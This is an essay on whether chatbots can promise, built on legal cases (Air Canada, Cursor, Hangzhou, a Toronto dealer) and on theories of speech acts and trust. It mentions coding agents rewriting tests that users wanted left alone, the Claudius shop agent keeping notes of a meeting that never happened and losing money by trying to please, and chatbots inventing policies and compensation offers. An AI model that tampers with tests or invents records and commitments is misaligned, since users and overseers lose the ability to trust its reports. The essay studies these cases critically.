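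The chatbot had described a refund policy, not what it or anybody else intended to do. The tribunal held that it made no difference whether the information came from the chatbot or a web page, so the same mistake on a web page would have led to the same result. Air Canada's duty resembles the one Owens's friend has when he predicts that he will come to the demonstration: to be careful about what he leads others to believe. Even so, the damages came close to what a broken promise would have cost the airline, because they covered the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it had used, so the case may not have involved a language model.

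An invented policy caused a milder dispute at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a support bot told a developer in April 2025 that each subscription covered only one device. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, replied publicly that no such policy existed. His correction was enough to fix the mistake, but if the bot had promised a refund, a correction would have taken something away from the customer.

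In a Hangzhou case, a chatbot's statement came closer to a promise. A user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When Liang challenged this, the chatbot said he would receive 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) sets out the court's reasons, relying on the court's announcement because the judgment was not public.

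The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding declaration under Chinese law. It also held that the chatbot wasn't the company's agent or messenger, since nothing showed that the company had used it to convey an offer of compensation. The court thought that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on such a statement, because the output of these systems is so uncertain. On the separate question of carelessness, it found that the company had taken reasonable precautions, including conspicuous warnings that AI-generated content might be inaccurate. According to Sixth Tone, the false information also hadn't affected Liang's later decisions.

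These rulings are compatible because the facts differed. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to someone who then spent money relying on its answer. Liang had lost nothing and wanted a company to honour an offer that no one there had made. Two decisions from different legal systems are weak grounds for a general rule, and a court might rule differently if a company had invited customers to negotiate with its chatbot.

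In June, Hughes (2026) reported a dispute in Toronto in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. According to the UCDA, a car dealers' association, a dealership's chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for a vehicle that needed major repairs. He asked for more. A salesperson then called to say the chatbot had made the offer by mistake, and the dealership offered $20,000 instead. The UCDA believes there was no enforceable contract. It has an interest in saying so, but the customer hadn't accepted the offer before the dealership withdrew it. If he had accepted at once, the dealership would have needed to argue that its chatbot had no authority to bind it.

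Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, warns companies against treating a chatbot's lack of authority as decisive. A chatbot with no authority to waive a fee can still mislead a customer who reasonably believes it has waived one. Whether that belief is reasonable depends partly on the company's choices, such as where it put the chatbot, what it invited customers to ask and whether it let the chatbot see their accounts.

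### Whether the chatbot itself made a promise

Someone can make a promise that a court would refuse to enforce, such as Nadia's promise to Tom that she would buy eggs. Philosophers use the term "speech act" for what a person does in saying something, such as asserting, promising or apologising, and they disagree about whether a chatbot can perform one.

A chatbot's lack of any intention to pay 100,000 yuan would not by itself rule out a promise, because people can make insincere promises. Sceptics usually argue instead that it lacks the intention to communicate. Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* gives a detailed version of this argument. He denies that language models can have intentions about other minds, but takes no position on whether they can have intentions at all.

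Tiehen starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from statistics alone. Church records from Murcia, Spain, show that between 1600 and 1836 rain was 71 per cent more likely on days when the church had held prayers for it within the past month. The researchers who studied the records think this is because the conditions behind a drought tended both to make people pray and to end in rain, not because prayer brought the rain. The numbers alone fit either explanation, and Tiehen thinks language models learn only from data of this sort.

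He then argues that understanding other minds means having a theory about causes, for example that beliefs and desires together lead people to act. If a model can't grasp causes, it doesn't know what a belief is. On the account of speech acts he favours, a speaker who asserts something intends to give the hearer a belief by getting her to recognise that very intention. A model that doesn't know what beliefs and intentions are can't intend this, so it can't assert or promise anything.

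Each step can be disputed, and Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim about these models is controversial. Models read a great many explicit statements about causes, including explanations of spurious correlations like the one in Murcia. Developers also train some of them by letting them act and rewarding the results, so those models don't learn only by watching. Models also do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Tiehen replies that they must be using a different mechanism from ours, but that mechanism might also be a way of understanding beliefs.

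Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, bases his scepticism on how engineers build these systems. A chatbot consists of a language model, which only predicts text, and software that organises the exchange into turns. Connolly sees no reason in this design to suppose that chatbots have intentions or beliefs, though he thinks they converse well enough to raise a problem for theories that explain conversation by such states. The design is weak evidence on its own, because a description of Nadia's neurons wouldn't mention her plan to buy eggs, even though she has one.

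Mitchell Green and Jan Michel took a more favourable view in 2022, arguing that artificial speakers can perform speech acts under certain conditions. Following the philosopher David Armstrong, they explain what a speaker means in terms of her objectives instead of her intentions. Whether a chatbot qualifies therefore depends on the system. A scheduling assistant that has the objective of getting a user to expect a reminder, and can send one, seems a better candidate than the chatbot that offered Liang money. But a promise requires more than a speech act, because someone must also owe the hearer something.

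Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) concentrate on this further requirement in *Chatbot apologies*. Apologies are closely related to promises because a full apology includes a commitment not to repeat the wrong. In one of their examples, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot apologised and said it wanted to help make things right, although the session contained no earlier answer.

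Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots have no beliefs about themselves. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of the word, and repeating another person's "I am angry" doesn't make someone believe that she is angry herself. They also argue that accepting an apology presupposes that whoever apologized is accountable and can credibly commit to doing better. This argument also applies to promises. If Nadia breaks her promise, Tom can blame her, and she can accept the blame and act differently next time. Copilot can produce the words of someone accepting blame, but it is hard to see what blaming it would involve beyond reporting a fault.

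The philosopher Fintan Mallory suggests that users treat a chatbot's output as assertion in a game of make-believe. The pretence can be useful because it directs them to claims about the world that they can check, much as people use the constellation Orion to find part of the sky without believing in a giant hunter. Magnus and colleagues accept this for assertions but not for apologies, because we usually learn nothing about anything else by pretending that a chatbot is sorry. Promises seem to fall in between. A user who pretends that a coding agent has promised to leave the tests alone may learn something about what it will do. She can check that against the agent's record, but pretending that the agent owes her something gives her nothing to check.

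Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that statements and promises always create commitments and entitlements between particular parties. He says that treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy doesn't explain who has the commitments, so responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need to broaden our idea of responsibility.

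Liang's case may not be an example of such a gap in responsibility, even though the court found neither the chatbot nor the company bound to pay him. A shop that misprints a voucher for a free television hasn't promised anyone a television, but it may have to compensate a customer who paid for a taxi to collect one. If chatbots can't promise, a company's duties may likewise go no further than compensating people for such losses. Löhr's argument is stronger if chatbots do perform speech acts, because then a commitment exists and someone must be bound by it.

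### Four candidates for the bound party

When a chatbot says "I will not edit the test files", the party bound by the promise, if any, might be the trained model, the session, the persona (the named character the user deals with) or the company. A bound party should still exist when the promise has to be kept and be able to remember what it promised. The person who received the promise should also be able to hold that party to it.

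| Candidate | Still exists when the promise falls due? | Can remember the promise? | Can the user hold it to the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Until the developer retires or replaces it | Ordinarily not, because conversations don't change its parameters | Only by getting the developer to retrain or withdraw it |
| Session | Only if the conversation is still going | While the words are in its input | She can object during the session, but not after it ends |
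| Persona | Often, even if the model changes | If someone stores the promise and supplies it again | She can complain to it, but its operator can rewrite it |
| Company | Usually | Through its records and staff | Yes, sometimes in court |

The trained model is also a poor candidate for what makes the promise because Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same model. If the model made the promises, a promise from Claudius to Cash to sell a hundred items in a week would have been a promise from the model to itself. A popular model also takes part in a huge number of conversations at once, and it would be odd if one user could commit it to avoiding test files while another was asking it to rewrite some.

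A chatbot's promise could bind the session in which it was made, since that session at least contains the words of the promise. In one test of sycophancy, models' stated intentions matched their behaviour only when both were in the same session. A session could therefore be bound by a promise about the next half hour, but not by one about the next morning if the user starts a new conversation by then.

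Personas can last much longer. Claudius kept its name, customers and shop while Anthropic replaced the model running it, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The staff dealt with Claudius and had no reason to care which model was running. If Claudius had promised one of them a crate of drinks for Friday, it would have been natural for that person to ask Claudius for it after the model changed.

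But a persona's memory depends on its records, which can be wrong. In the first phase, Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never taken place. A persona with such notes might sincerely report promises it hadn't made and forget ones it had. Even accurate notes may not guide what it does. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, a file of past decisions had a negligible effect on two of the three models. A persona also can't be held accountable for much by itself. Claudius had a balance to spend, but the money belonged to the people running the experiment, who could have closed the shop or given Claudius's name to another agent.

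The company is the only candidate that clearly meets all three conditions, but it may never have promised anything. Companies normally make promises through people they have authorised, and the court in Hangzhou found no such authorisation. Someone who shares Atiyah's view of promising could say that a company is bound if customers can reasonably take its chatbot to be speaking for it. Owens, who holds that nobody promises by accident, would have to find some earlier act by which the company gave its chatbot the role of speaking for it. A public statement that the company will honour any price its chatbot quotes would be enough.

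The business that puts a chatbot on its website often buys the model from another company, and the customer may not know which one. In *Moffatt*, only the airline had a relationship with the customer, and the tribunal based the duty of care on that relationship. A developer whose model invents an offer on another firm's website might be accountable to that firm, but it is harder to see how the developer would have promised the customer anything.

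### Relying on a chatbot and trusting somebody

In 1986, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walks. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. On Baier's view, someone who trusts a person relies on that person's good will, and so can be betrayed.

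In 1994, Richard Holton put more weight on the attitude of the person who trusts. A person may be angry when her car breaks down but feel betrayed when a friend lets her down. Holton thinks trusting someone means relying on them and being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down. He also thinks people can decide to trust someone without first believing that the person will do as hoped, as when an actor in a trust exercise falls backwards for others to catch. Tom may do something similar when he plans breakfast around Nadia's promise although she often falls asleep.

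Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment in 2014. To trust Nadia to buy eggs is to believe that she has a commitment to buy them and to rely on her to meet it. Commitments in Hawley's sense include more than promises, but they are closer to promises than to commitments in Bratman's sense, because Nadia can't acquire one towards Tom just by making a private plan. Hawley's account also explains why distrust is more than a decision not to rely on somebody. Tom doesn't distrust a neighbour for not buying eggs if the neighbour never offered to buy them.

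If only a trained model stands behind a chatbot's words, and no person or company is bound by them, users can still rely on the chatbot as Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walks. They can test how often it does what it says and plan accordingly. When it fails, they learn that it is less reliable than they thought, but on Hawley's account they would be mistaken to distrust it, because distrust is appropriate only towards someone who has a commitment.

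A session or a persona makes the reactions Holton describes more likely. Someone who has spent an afternoon repairing code with an agent may feel betrayed when it rewrites a test. On Holton's account, she can have trusted the agent, because the account concerns her attitude. But whether betrayal was a fitting reaction depends on whether the agent owed her anything and, on Baier's account, also on whether it had any good will for her to rely on. Claudius's eagerness to please looks a little like good will, but it led to losses for the business Claudius was supposed to run.

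Companies can be trusted, most easily on Hawley's account, since a company can take on commitments even if it has no good will towards its customers. Moffatt could trust Air Canada to describe its fares correctly while relying on the chatbot only as he would rely on a printed timetable. But customers can trust a company only to do what it has committed to do. A firm that sells a coding agent may have committed to keeping customers' files private but made no commitment that the agent will leave their tests alone. A user can then trust the firm about privacy, but for the tests she has to rely on the agent's record or on a setting that stops it from changing them.

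Hawley later argued that being trustworthy largely means avoiding commitments one can't meet, as well as meeting those one has. By that standard, a company shouldn't let its chatbot offer compensation that no one has agreed to pay. The court in Hangzhou accepted the company's warnings about inaccurate content as part of its reasonable care. Such a warning gives a user good reason to doubt what the chatbot says about a university campus, but she can't learn from it whether the company will honor an offer of money.
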